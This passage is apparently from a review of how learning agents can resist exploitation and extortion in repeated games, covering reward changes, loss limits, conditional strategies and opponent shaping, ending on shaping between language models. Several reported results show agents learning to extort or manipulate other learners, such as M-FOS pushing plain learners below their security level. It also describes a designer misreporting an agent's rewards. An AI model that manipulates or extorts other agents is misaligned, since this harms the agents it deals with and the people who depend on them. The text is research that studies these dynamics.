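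In another set of simulations, rewards depended directly on both players' payoffs. When b/c was low, individuals evolved to dislike both inequality and the other player's success. Above a certain value of b/c, they evolved a reward that grew with the product of the two payoffs, so a higher payoff for one player made the other's payoff more rewarding.

This concern for others did not increase mutual cooperation. Instead, mutual defection was replaced by one player cooperating while the other defected. The most common type at high b/c found all four outcomes rewarding, including being exploited, so it could settle into that outcome. Concern for the other player is therefore a weak protection unless the learner also finds being exploited unrewarding.

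McAvoy and colleagues combine the two motives in a rule they call *fairness-mediated team learning*. When the two players' payoffs are close, the learner favours changes to its strategy that raise the combined payoff. When one player is well ahead, it favours changes that narrow the gap. They compare this rule with selfish learning, which accepts a small random change to a strategy whenever it raises the learner's own payoff.

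In one of their games, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. When two selfish learners played each other from random starting strategies, about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. When just one of the two used the team rule, most pairs ended up cooperating.

The team rule can even lead a pair out of permanent defection. When both players always defect, they earn the same, so the team learner focuses on raising the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. The selfish player can then gain or lose depending on how it responds. Once the team learner's cooperation depends on what the selfish player does, cooperating becomes the selfish player's best reply. If the selfish player gets too far ahead, the team learner switches to closing the gap between their payoffs.

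The learner needs to care about both the total payoff and fairness. A learner that cared only about the total tended to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner defected. A learner that cared only about fairness reached equal but low payoffs. A learner that combined fairness with selfishness did about as well as a purely selfish one.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules themselves compete, with the more successful rule spreading. The winner depended on how many chances players had to revise their strategies before evolution compared their payoffs:

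- With fewer than about 20 revisions, selfish learning won.
- With slightly more, whichever rule was already common tended to stay.
- After about 60, the team rule took over even from a small initial share.

Given enough time, the team rule displaced selfish learning in every version of the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt studied. Selfish learning could survive in games where two selfish learners already reach a high total payoff, even if they share it unfairly. One example is a game in which the two players together do best when exactly one of them defects. Evolution in this model depends on average payoffs, so a learner that does well in some pairs and badly in others is under no pressure to change.

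These results don't carry over directly to a plain learner with one term added to its reward. Both rules compare the expected payoffs of whole strategies instead of learning from single rounds. The team rule also requires knowing the other player's payoff, which a learner may be unable to observe in many settings, such as the cyberattack.

### Feuds and misjudged provocation

A preference for retaliation works best when the other player doesn't have one. In the theft game, a rigid punisher loses 3 units per round and a thief that always steals loses 2, for as long as they keep meeting. Losses grow if the punished player can retaliate. With the same payoffs, two players who punish each other in every round lose 5 units each, so each loses more in a single round than was lost to the original theft.

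Wolff's *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation* adds this kind of counter-punishment to an evolutionary model and finds that retaliation evolves by itself. Punishment can still raise cooperation, but it can't sustain full cooperation if mutations keep producing new behaviours.

Mistakes can start feuds too. Suppose the other player accidentally causes a loss of 2 in a fraction a of rounds, and the victim punishes it every time. If the other player accepts the punishment, each accident costs the victim 3. If it retaliates and a ten-round feud follows, each accident costs 53. A victim that never punishes loses 2 per round to theft, so always punishing is the better policy only if

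- a is below 2/3 when the other player accepts punishment, or
- a is below 2/53, about one accident in 27 rounds, when accidents lead to feuds.

Recognising accidents would avoid much of this problem, but a simple bonus for punishing losses doesn't distinguish accidents from theft. Human anger may have a similar limitation. In *Payback without Bookkeeping*, Wiegman argues that motives such as anger and vengefulness have simple, ancient origins and drive people to retaliate without fully considering the consequences. Telling deliberate from accidental harm takes more complex abilities, which researchers have found in only a handful of species besides humans. Wiegman thinks these abilities are more likely to come from other mechanisms that interact with the urge for payback than from the urge itself.

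A designer also has to choose which motive to copy. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) considers revenge, deterrence and relative payoff as competing motives. The bonus for punishing theft resembles revenge, while the penalty for being behind concerns relative payoff. If punishing costs 1 and does 4 units of damage, it narrows the gap to a richer player by 3. A learner with a penalty weight w above 1/3 would therefore find it rewarding to attack anyone far enough ahead, even a player who had done nothing to it. Refusing an extortion factor of 3 requires a weight above 1/2, so a learner that can resist this extortioner will also attack innocent players who are far enough ahead, if it gets the chance.

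### Who works out the right reward?

A sceptic could reply that altering the reward only shifts the strategic reasoning from the learner to the designer, leaving the learner to carry out the result. To set the bonus in the theft game, the designer has to know that thieves respond to punishment, how much payoff an agent gives up by punishing, and that the bonus should be between 1 and 3.

The evolutionary simulations address part of this objection, because no designer chose the final rewards. Selection acted on material payoffs over whole lifetimes, which were long enough for deterrence to bring benefits. We could even see the evolving population as a plain learner on a longer time scale, which would also make it harder to extort. But each individual still learns from an altered reward, and it benefits because its ancestors' losses shaped that reward.

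The simulations by McNamara, Houston and Leimar also assumed part of the result by allowing a bias in how learners valued the better role relative to the worse one, so selection had to find only the size of that bias. Dridi and Akçay left all four rewards free to evolve, which produced conditional cooperators, selfish learners and several other types rather than a single form of protection. The shares of these types changed with the benefits of cooperation.

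A reward that evolved or was designed for one situation can also be wrong for another. A hawk that overvalues a resource by a fifth gains from this only while others are learning to avoid the hawk. If it has to find the same resource alone, it has no one to deter, but it will still give up as much as 2.4 for something worth 2. McNamara, Houston and Leimar therefore question whether one learning rule can serve for dealing with both nature and other players. Using different rewards for the two would help, but the agent would first have to recognise which situation it was in.

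## Protection by fixed floors and conditional strategies

A designer can also add a mechanism that restricts how the agent plays without changing its reward function. The mechanism might cap how much the agent can lose, or make its cooperation depend on what the other player does.

### A limit on losses

Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, describe M-Qubed, a relative of the Q-learner with a built-in loss limit. It remembers the last round, knows its own payoffs, and sees the other player's moves but not the other player's payoffs. It combines three tendencies:

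- *Best response.* It plays the action with the highest estimate. If no estimate is above what its security level would be worth, it plays the strategy that guarantees that level.
- *Optimism.* Its estimates start at the highest possible value, so it keeps trying risky actions until experience brings them down.
- *Caution.* It tracks how far its total payoff has fallen below what its security level would have earned. Once this loss reaches a set tolerance, it plays the guaranteed strategy in every later round.

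Until M-Qubed reaches its loss limit, it follows the cautious rule with probability (loss/tolerance)^10 and the best-response rule otherwise. This probability is about 0.1% when losses have used up half the tolerance and 35% when they have used up nine tenths. The cautious rule plays the action with the highest estimate until the limit is reached, so the sharp change in behavior comes at the limit.

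In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Crandall and Goodrich's settings give M-Qubed a loss tolerance of 1,000 to 2,000 units. Its expected loss can exceed this tolerance by at most one round's loss, so after 300,000 rounds its expected payoff per round is at most 0.007 below its security level, whatever the other player does.

Crandall and Goodrich tested this in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always knew M-Qubed's current probabilities. M-Qubed lost almost every round at first but recovered to its security level after about 3,500 rounds. A version that could not play the strategy that guarantees this level kept losing for the whole game.

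They also ran a tournament in which M-Qubed and 16 other learning algorithms played each other in twelve games. M-Qubed had the highest average payoff, 0.616 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the runner-up had 0.600. M-Qubed also came first in the prisoner's dilemma, but it earned only about 1.5 per round in the payoffs used here, which is closer to the payoff for mutual defection than to the payoff for mutual cooperation.

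The loss limit contributed less to these results than optimism did. Without optimism, M-Qubed would have almost died out in evolutionary tournaments of games where players can gain by cooperating. Removing the limit halved its share of the population in zero-sum games, but even then ordinary learners often could not exploit it.

The limit doesn't protect against extortion. An opponent that cooperates fully with a factor-3 extortioner earns 1.91, which is above its security level, so M-Qubed would record no loss. M-Qubed also did badly in games where a player gains by insisting on its favourite outcome. It came tenth in the battle of the sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing it. The algorithms that did better kept repeating the action that could bring their highest payoff.

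Past gains can also delay when the limit takes effect. After 10,000 rounds of mutual cooperation, M-Qubed is 20,000 units above its floor, and it would have to lose all of that before its recorded loss began to grow. Its estimates would probably adjust sooner, but the guarantee doesn't require this.

The security level is the most an agent can guarantee itself, so a designer cannot protect the agent further by raising the floor. To get more, the agent has to give the other player a reason to cooperate.

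### Tit-for-tat between trained policies

Tit-for-tat gives the other player a reason to cooperate, but it assumes that cooperating is a single move. In most settings it is a pattern of behaviour. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) uses a game in which a red player and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

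Before the game, their agent trains two policies for each player. The cooperative policies maximise the sum of both players' rewards, and the selfish ones maximise each player's own. The rewards are therefore altered in training, but only to work out what cooperation looks like. During play, a fixed rule chooses between the two policies:

1. After each move by its partner, the agent estimates how much the partner gained compared with the cooperative move, assuming cooperation afterwards.
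2. It adds this gain to a running debit.
3. When the debit passes a threshold, it plays selfishly for long enough to cost the partner several times the debit. It then clears the debit and returns to cooperation.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner that defects once gains 5 − 3 = 2. Lerer and Peysakhovich set the threshold to 1 and the multiple to 4, so the partner has to lose more than 4 × 2 = 8. It loses 2 in each round of mutual defection compared with mutual cooperation, so the punishment lasts five rounds if we ignore discounting.

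The table gives average points from 1,000-step coin games. If the other player ever departs from the move the unforgiving agent expects of a cooperator, the agent plays selfishly from then on.

| First player | Second player | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 69 | 69 |
| Cooperative | Selfish | −56 | 108 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional | Cooperative | 69 | 66 |
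| Conditional | Selfish | −14 | 33 |
| Conditional | Conditional | 63 | 63 |
| Unforgiving | Unforgiving | 2 | 2 |

A partner earns 66 points by cooperating with the conditional agent and only 33 by being selfish. When Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed the conditional agent's rule and let a selfish learner train against it, the learner became cooperative. But the agent loses 14 points to a partner that stays selfish, because it offers cooperation again after every punishment. It would have earned 2 points if it had played selfishly too. A loss limit like M-Qubed's could stop these repeated losses.

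The unforgiving pair shows that one false detection of cheating can end cooperation for good. Neither agent was trying to cheat, but each had trained its own version of the cooperative policies, and the versions sometimes differed on the right move.

The conditional agent's threshold prevents some of these errors from triggering a punishment, but errors in one direction add up. If the agent overestimates its partner's gain by 0.01 whenever the partner takes a different but equally good route, 100 such moves trigger a punishment. A higher threshold would make these mistaken punishments rarer, but would also let a careful cheat take more before being caught.

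### Tit-for-tat between learners

Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent finishes training before it plays. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) consider agents that keep learning during the game. A partner that is still learning makes many poor moves, so an agent that judged each move separately would punish it constantly. Their *learning tit-for-tat* therefore checks whether the partner is learning to cooperate.

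The agent defines cooperation using a *welfare function*, which scores outcomes for the two players together. In the experiments, this is the sum of their rewards. The agent then compares how well two models fit its partner's recent moves. The first models a learner that maximises the welfare function but still explores, and the second is a flexible model fitted to the partner's actual moves. If the flexible model fits clearly better, the agent spends the next 20-step episode minimising its partner's reward.

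The agent also announces when it is punishing, and a partner using the same method doesn't retaliate. This prevents feuds only if the partner understands and believes the announcement.

Clifton and Riché measured how the test's strictness affected payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2. A lenient test requires stronger evidence to reject the cooperative explanation. The exploiter in the table simulates a lenient test and defects only when it expects to pass. Each cell gives the agent's average payoff over 4,000 steps, then its partner's.

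| Agent's test | Partner uses the same test | Partner is the exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| Lenient | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

Under the strict test, the exploiter did worse than an honest partner, while the lenient test let it gain by making the agent worse off. The strict test also seems to lower honest pairs' payoffs slightly, but the difference is uncertain because standard errors are as large as 0.1. In longer games, every combination Clifton and Riché tried ended in mutual cooperation, so the exploiter's advantage was temporary.

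Better statistics cannot help if the two designers chose different welfare functions. Suppose two agents can follow one of three plans, and each gets 0 if they don't agree on one:

| Plan | First agent | Second agent | Sum | Smaller payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 |

If the first agent maximises the sum of the payoffs and the second maximises the smaller payoff, the first follows plan A and the second follows plan B. Each then correctly concludes that the other isn't following the same welfare function and punishes it, and more data would only make both more certain of this conclusion.

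Clifton and Riché say that designers would ideally agree on a welfare function before deploying their agents. Even then, a designer could gain by misreporting its agent's rewards. For example, suppose both sides agree to maximise the smaller payoff, and the second designer reports half its agent's true rewards. Plan B then appears to give that agent 2.5 and plan C 3, so they choose plan C, and the agent gets 6 instead of 5. The experiments avoid this problem by letting each agent see the other's rewards.

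### Making extortion unprofitable

None of these agents was designed to resist extortion. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) looks for *unbending* strategies, against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands. The extortioner can then earn more by lowering its extortion factor towards 1, the value at which the players split the payoff equally.

One example is a generous zero-determinant strategy. With the payoffs used here, it can cooperate with these probabilities:

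- 100% after mutual cooperation
- 30% after it cooperated and the other player defected
- 80% after it defected and the other player cooperated
- 20% after mutual defection

This forces its own shortfall from 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, to be twice the other player's. If s_X is the extortioner's average payoff and s_Y the generous player's, two relations now hold at once:

s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1)

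s_Y − 3 = 2(s_X − 3)

The second gives s_Y = 2s_X − 3. Putting this into the first gives

s_X = (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1)

which falls as the extortion factor χ rises. The table compares this with what happens when the extortioner's opponent always cooperates. Each cell gives the extortioner's payoff, then its opponent's.

| Extortion factor | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent is unbending |
|---|---|---|
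| 1.5 | 3.31, 2.54 | 2.50, 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.05, 1.11 |

Raising the extortioner's factor from 1.5 to 10 increases its payoff against a cooperator but reduces it against the unbending player. With a factor of 3, refusing to give in lowers the unbending player's payoff by 0.51 per round and the extortioner's by 1.53. Participants in the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues similarly hurt the extortioner more than themselves.

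The sacrifice is worthwhile only if the extortioner adapts, and a plain learner in the unbending player's place would drift back to full cooperation. Chen and Fu also let both sides adapt and found that unbending players could still enforce fairness, as long as they stayed partly unbending.

Pavlov is unbending only when the payoffs for defecting on a cooperator and for cooperating with a defector add up to less than twice the payoff for mutual defection. The usual payoffs fail this condition, since 5 + 0 is more than 2. One of Chen and Fu's other games meets it, with payoffs of 2 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating with a defector. In that game, an extortioner with a factor of 3 averages −0.52 against Pavlov's −0.17, because the factor multiplies losses as well as gains.

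A player that isn't an extortioner can still exploit an unbending strategy. In their companion paper, Chen and Fu examine a game where a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b. With b = 4 and c = 1, one of their unbending strategies cooperates after 75% of the rounds in which only it cooperated, and after 31% of mutual defections. A learner that starts close to always defecting would earn less by cooperating slightly more, so it stays there. It earns 2.22 per round, less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. The unbending player cooperates 56% of the time and averages −0.56, below its security level of 0.

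### Learning to enforce equal payoffs

Researchers derived these strategies mathematically. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent can also learn one by itself. Its *enforcer* learns to make both players' long-run payoffs equal, whatever the other player does.

The method turns this long-run goal into a condition on pairs of neighbouring rounds. Ignoring discounting, the agent looks for a strategy and a number ψ for each of its own moves such that, in every round,

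own payoff − other's payoff = ψ(this move) − expected ψ(next move)

When these differences are added up over a long game, each ψ cancels against the next, so the average gap between the players goes to zero. Tit-for-tat meets the condition with ψ = 0 for cooperating and ψ = 5 for defecting:

| Own move, other's move | Payoff gap | ψ of this move | Next move | ψ of next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
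| C, C | 0 | 0 | C | 0 |
| C, D | −5 | 0 | D | 5 |
| D, C | 5 | 5 | C | 0 |
| D, D | 0 | 5 | D | 5 |

The enforcer has one neural network for its strategy and another for ψ. After each round it adjusts both to shrink the difference between the two sides of the equation. McAvoy and colleagues trained it against 100 random memory-one opponents in turn, in games that averaged 100 rounds. Its strategy was easy to exploit at the start and closely resembled tit-for-tat by the end.

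The enforcer learns from experience without a model of its opponent, but this doesn't count as escape by a plain learner because the enforcer doesn't try to maximise its own payoff. Two players who always defect both earn 1, and these equal payoffs fully satisfy the enforcer's objective. It relies on the other player to seek a higher payoff and discover that cooperating raises both payoffs. A plain learner in the same training would mostly learn to defect, since that is the best reply to most randomly chosen strategies.

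The enforcer also has to see the other player's rewards and must stick to its strategy once it has found one. McAvoy and colleagues describe this commitment as the enforcer effectively removing itself from the game. Their result means that the designer does not have to calculate a fair strategy, but still has to choose fairness as the goal and commit the agent to it.

Enforcing exactly equal payoffs is also harsher than playing the generous strategy. If payoffs must be equal and the extortioner's gain above 1 must be three times its opponent's, both gains are zero and both players earn 1. The same is true for any factor above 1, so an extortioner that lowers its factor from 3 to 1.5 earns no more than before. Against the generous strategy, the same change would earn it 0.3 more per round. An extortioner that learns by small steps therefore has a reason to become fairer only against the generous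 strategy.

### The price of caution

Too much caution can cost more than exploitation. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a new partner uses either tit-for-tat or always-defect. An agent can play tit-for-tat itself or always defect:

| Partner | Agent plays tit-for-tat | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 |
| Always-defect | 9 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat risks 1 unit to gain 16, so it has the higher average payoff if the chance of an honest partner is above 1/17, or about 6%. An agent that judges its options by the worst outcome would still defect. Even if nine partners in ten were honest, it would give up 16 units with each honest partner to save 1 with the other. *Risk-sensitive* methods, which give extra weight to bad outcomes, therefore need that weight to be chosen carefully. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) studies this kind of cooperation among learners whose partners keep changing.

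Similarly, a run of unlucky exploration may push M-Qubed's losses past the limit, after which it plays its guaranteed strategy forever, even if its partner would have learned to cooperate. A higher limit makes this less likely but allows bigger losses.

Pedersen and Crandall (2026), in *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems*, score an agent against cooperative and uncooperative partners and keep the lower score. When the cooperative partner plays tit-for-tat and the uncooperative one always defects, agents that always defect or always cooperate score 0. Pedersen and Crandall also note that M-Qubed learns too slowly to adapt to unfamiliar partners in real time, and that its exploration method is hard to build into deep reinforcement learning. Their alternative for deep learners trains first on random choices and then on the choices that look best. It scored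 higher than ordinary exploration in three test settings.

No method can avoid every such loss. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learning algorithm reliably learns to cooperate with all adaptive partners, even when each partner is sure to cooperate with some fixed strategy. The problem can arise even with very simple partners. In one example game, two players earn 1 if they both choose Left or both choose Right. One partner will match the agent forever if the agent's first move is Left, and never otherwise. Another does the same for Right. Each would cooperate with an agent that always played the correct side, but the agent must make its first move before it can tell which partner it faces.

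Such partners hurt themselves by continuing to punish the agent for past moves, since they also earn nothing when the moves don't match. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore discuss replacing the guarantee against every partner with one against partners that adapt rationally to the agent's behaviour.

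## Protection by modelling how the other player learns

An agent can choose its actions to influence what the other player learns, which researchers call *opponent shaping*. It can use shaping to extort a learner, but it might also use shaping to protect itself, because it may have a reason to refuse if it can foresee how others will respond to its refusals.

Most of the early experiments use a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Defecting on a cooperator therefore pays 2, mutual cooperation 1, mutual defection 0 and cooperating with a defector −1. The security level is 0. (Some of the papers subtract 2 from all these payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma results below add it back, which changes nobody's incentives.)

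### Looking one update ahead

A plain policy gradient learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its long-run payoff given both players' current strategies. Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that set those strategies. LOLA, the algorithm of Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, instead tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after the other player's next update. It assumes that the other player is a plain learner, so Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, where η is the size of the other player's step and ∇₂ is the slope with respect to θ₂. For small steps, this gives the update

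θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ [ ∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂ ]

where δ is LOLA's own step size. The first term is ordinary policy gradient. The extra term multiplies how much LOLA would benefit from a change in the other player's strategy by how far LOLA can alter the direction of that change.

A small example shows why this leads to reciprocity. Suppose LOLA cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperated and q after its partner defected, and the partner cooperates at a steady rate y. Ignoring discounting, LOLA cooperates in a fraction q + (p − q)y of rounds, so

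V₁ = 2y − [q + (p − q)y]

V₂ = 2[q + (p − q)y] − y

Let p, q and y all start at 0.5, with η = 0.5. The pushes on LOLA's two probabilities are:

| | Immediate effect on own payoff | Effect through the partner's next update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, after the partner cooperated | −0.5 | +2 | +1.5 |
| q, after the partner defected | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 |

A plain learner would lower both probabilities until it always defected. LOLA raises p and lowers q, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. Once p exceeds q by more than 1/2, the partner gets a higher payoff by cooperating, so a plain partner learns to cooperate. The effect depends on the partner learning quickly enough. If η were below 1/8, LOLA would also start by lowering p, because it would lose more by rewarding the partner than it would gain from the partner's one small update.

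In Foerster and colleagues' experiments with exact slopes, pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94 per round and pairs of plain learners averaged 0.02. When the agents had to estimate the slopes from sampled games, LOLA pairs still averaged 0.83. When a LOLA agent played a plain learner, the LOLA agent earned 0.72 and the plain learner earned 0.46, much more than it would have earned with another plain learner.

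LOLA also seemed hard to exploit. Against a LOLA agent, a "second-order" version, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, earned 0.83, while an ordinary LOLA agent earned 0.96. Foerster and colleagues left open whether a method that searches more widely than gradient steps could do better.

LOLA needs to know or at least estimate the other player's strategy. In the coin game, LOLA agents that could read each other's parameters picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer the parameters from behaviour.

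LOLA's assumption that the other player is a plain learner is also false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt itself. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1 at the other's expense, but if both go straight, each loses 100. LOLA averaged 0.94 against a plain learner by going straight until the learner swerved, while two LOLA agents averaged about −86 each.

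### Treating whole episodes as single moves

Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS (short for Model-Free Opponent Shaping), replaces LOLA's formula with a longer game:

1. M-FOS chooses a strategy for the next episode.
2. Both players play the episode, and M-FOS receives its payoff from it as a reward.
3. The other player updates its strategy by its own learning rule.
4. After 100 episodes, M-FOS updates its way of choosing strategies and starts again with a new opponent.

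M-FOS can learn this longer game with standard reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the most successful candidates. It doesn't need the other player's gradients or learning rule. In the prisoner's dilemma it takes the other player's current strategy as input, but in the coin game it gets only past play.

Lu and colleagues let the algorithms train against each other in the prisoner's dilemma:

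| First player | Second player | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learner | Plain learner | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA | Plain learner | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS | Plain learner | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

M-FOS pushes the plain learner below its security level, something a fixed extortioner could not do to a player that had found its best reply. It does this by changing strategy faster than the learner can follow. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then keeps switching between near-extortion and outright defection, so the learner is always partway through adjusting to the previous strategy.

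Lu and colleagues tested this explanation with an opponent that sees M-FOS's next strategy and computes its best reply before each episode. M-FOS could no longer profit from slow learning, but it still earned 1.29 with a strategy close to a zero-determinant one. This corresponds to an extortion factor of about 3 if the opponent cooperated fully. Faster learning therefore protects an agent's security level but doesn't prevent extortion.

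The result against LOLA answers Foerster and colleagues' open question, but it depends on how M-FOS was trained. Lu and colleagues trained it with a genetic algorithm and with reinforcement learning, and reported the better score for each pairing. Only the version trained with the genetic algorithm exploited LOLA. The version trained with reinforcement learning ended up cooperating with it, with scores of 0.97 for M-FOS and 0.98 for LOLA.

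M-FOS agents cooperated with each other after training first against only plain learners and then increasingly often against other M-FOS agents. Lu and colleagues added this schedule because training two M-FOS agents side by side without it is unstable and depends heavily on their starting points.

In the coin game, a plain learner playing against M-FOS picked up more coins of its own colour, but it scored −24.6 while M-FOS scored 44.3. Two plain learners scored 4.25 each, and two M-FOS agents scored 20.6 each. A later survey, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), therefore overstates the result when it describes M-FOS as guiding a plain learner towards "socially optimal cooperation".

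### Learning-aware policy gradients

Meulemans and colleagues explain why the schedule works. They also correct a flaw in how M-FOS assigns credit when it learns by policy gradient.

The flaw concerns *batches*. A plain learner typically plays B games in parallel and updates on their average, so one action in one game moves its update by only about 1/B. But the updated strategy then affects all B games. The right credit for an action is therefore

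1/B × [ remaining rewards in this episode of this game + rewards in later episodes of all B games ]

M-FOS's rule leaves out the 1/B factor for the current episode, so with B = 16 it gives immediate rewards 16 times too much weight compared with the effect on the other player's learning. Meulemans and colleagues trained the same neural network under both rules in a mixed group. Agents that used the corrected rule, COALA-PG, learned to cooperate with each other, while those that used the M-FOS rule all ended up defecting.

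To find out where the cooperation comes from, Meulemans and colleagues studied a simpler version of the prisoner's dilemma in which they could calculate payoffs exactly. Each agent used a memory-one strategy, which consisted of a probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round and a fifth for the opening move. They call an agent *learning-aware* if its training accounts for how its actions affect the other player's later updates.

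Learning-aware agents trained against plain learners learned to extort them, even when they started from always-defect. Meulemans and colleagues fitted the zero-determinant formula to the strategies from 64 runs, and it fitted them well but fitted random strategies badly. An exact match was unlikely because these agents maximise their payoff over the learner's whole training, including the period before the learner learns to cooperate.

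Two such extortioners then trained against each other and became cooperative. An extortionate strategy rewards its opponent for cooperating more, so each agent could increase its own reward by cooperating more. Neither could extort the other as it had extorted plain learners, because neither updated its strategy after every episode the way a plain learner does.

The company an agent keeps during training therefore matters a great deal:

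| Training group | What learning-aware agents learn |
|---|---|
| Plain learners only | To extort them |
| Learning-aware agents only | To defect |
| Both kinds | To cooperate with each other and shape plain learners |

In a group of only learning-aware agents, nobody sees how a strategy changes an opponent's later behaviour, so the agents have no incentive to leave mutual defection. If plain learners are added, an agent that always defects can gain by sometimes cooperating after a round in which it defected and its opponent cooperated, because this teaches a plain learner that cooperation brings a reward. Always-defect is then no longer an equilibrium. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium either, because a slightly different strategy shapes plain learners faster, but the agents that leave tit-for-tat still cooperate fully with each other.

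The same reasoning explains the odd result that LOLA pairs cooperated less when they looked further ahead. Each LOLA agent simulates a plain learner that starts from the other agent's current strategy. After one or two simulated updates, this learner still resembles the real opponent, which resists extortion. After 20, it is easy to extort, so each agent learns a strategy that would work against the simulated learner but not the real opponent, and both earn little.

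Shaping can also benefit the player being shaped. In a small game where two agents harvest apples and must clean a river to keep them growing, COALA-PG agents got plain learners to do more of the cleaning and to "zap" less often (zapping freezes the other player for five steps). The plain learners were exploited in the division of work, but they earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, because there were more apples.

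### Is this just a longer game?

LOLA clearly has an added mechanism, but M-FOS and COALA-PG are harder to classify. They look like plain learners with a long horizon if we count a whole series of episodes as one game and the other player's learning as part of the environment.

This would undermine the time-scale argument that a learner cannot connect paying an extortionist with costs that arrive much later. If each attacker gives up after ten refusals in a row but otherwise stays for 200 days, paying throughout costs 20,000 dollars per attacker and refusing throughout costs 1,500. A learner that explores day by day would almost never refuse ten times in a row, but one that chooses a single policy per attacker, and explores with one attacker in ten, would soon try refusing throughout and discover that it costs less.

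However, the longer horizon helps only if the attacker eventually responds to refusals. If it attacks on all 200 days regardless, refusing costs 30,000 dollars and the learner does better by paying. The learner would need a horizon that covers several attackers to learn about its reputation.

The agent also needs extensive training. To learn to shape plain learners, a COALA-PG agent trained for 3,000 iterations, each against 128 opponents, with 16 parallel games of 200 rounds per opponent. In total, it played about 1.2 billion rounds against 384,000 learners. An agent that faces one extortionist in its lifetime cannot get this experience, so a designer has to simulate the extortionists and needs some idea of how real ones behave. COALA-PG's rule for assigning credit also uses the batch size and the times when the other player updates.

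A long horizon can formally turn shaping into ordinary reinforcement learning, but it doesn't give the same protection to a learner that starts from scratch and has only one opponent. I would count the long horizon as a setting and the rehearsal as help from the designer.

### Inferring how a co-player behaves

A newer experiment also removes the longer game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks that see the full history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against memory-one strategies with randomly chosen probabilities. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced.

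One version of the agent used A2C, a standard policy gradient method with a learned baseline. Each A2C agent maximised its own payoff and treated everyone else as part of the environment, so it was a plain learner in the strict sense. These agents learned to cooperate with each other, and so did agents of a second version, which learned to predict the course of the game and chose moves using those predictions.

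Both of the following changes led to mutual defection instead:

- Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies, so that agents trained only against another learner.
- They told each agent at the start who its opponent was.

The random strategies require an agent to work out during the game what its opponent is doing and adapt to it. This *in-context learning* changes the agent's behaviour within a game without changing the network's weights, and it also lets other players influence the agent. An agent that already knows its opponent does not need to adapt in this way, so others cannot shape it within the game.

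Weis and colleagues confirmed each step with the predictive version. They first trained an agent against random strategies only, and it learned to find the best reply to each one during play. They then froze its weights and trained a second agent against it, and the second agent learned to extort the first. When two extortioners trained this way played each other, both became more cooperative, within games and from one update to the next.

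Plain learners can thus escape mutual defection without any change to their goals or learning rule, if they train in a suitably varied group. But the experiment is weaker evidence that they can escape exploitation. The cooperation arose between agents that had trained together, and the result with the frozen agent shows that being good at adapting can make a learner easy to extort.

### Shaping between language models

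*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model can shape how another learns. Both agents were copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a small model from 2024. They played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, giving each move as a single letter.

The plain agent updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, and its prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred across those episodes. The count gave it some evidence of how the other agent was learning.

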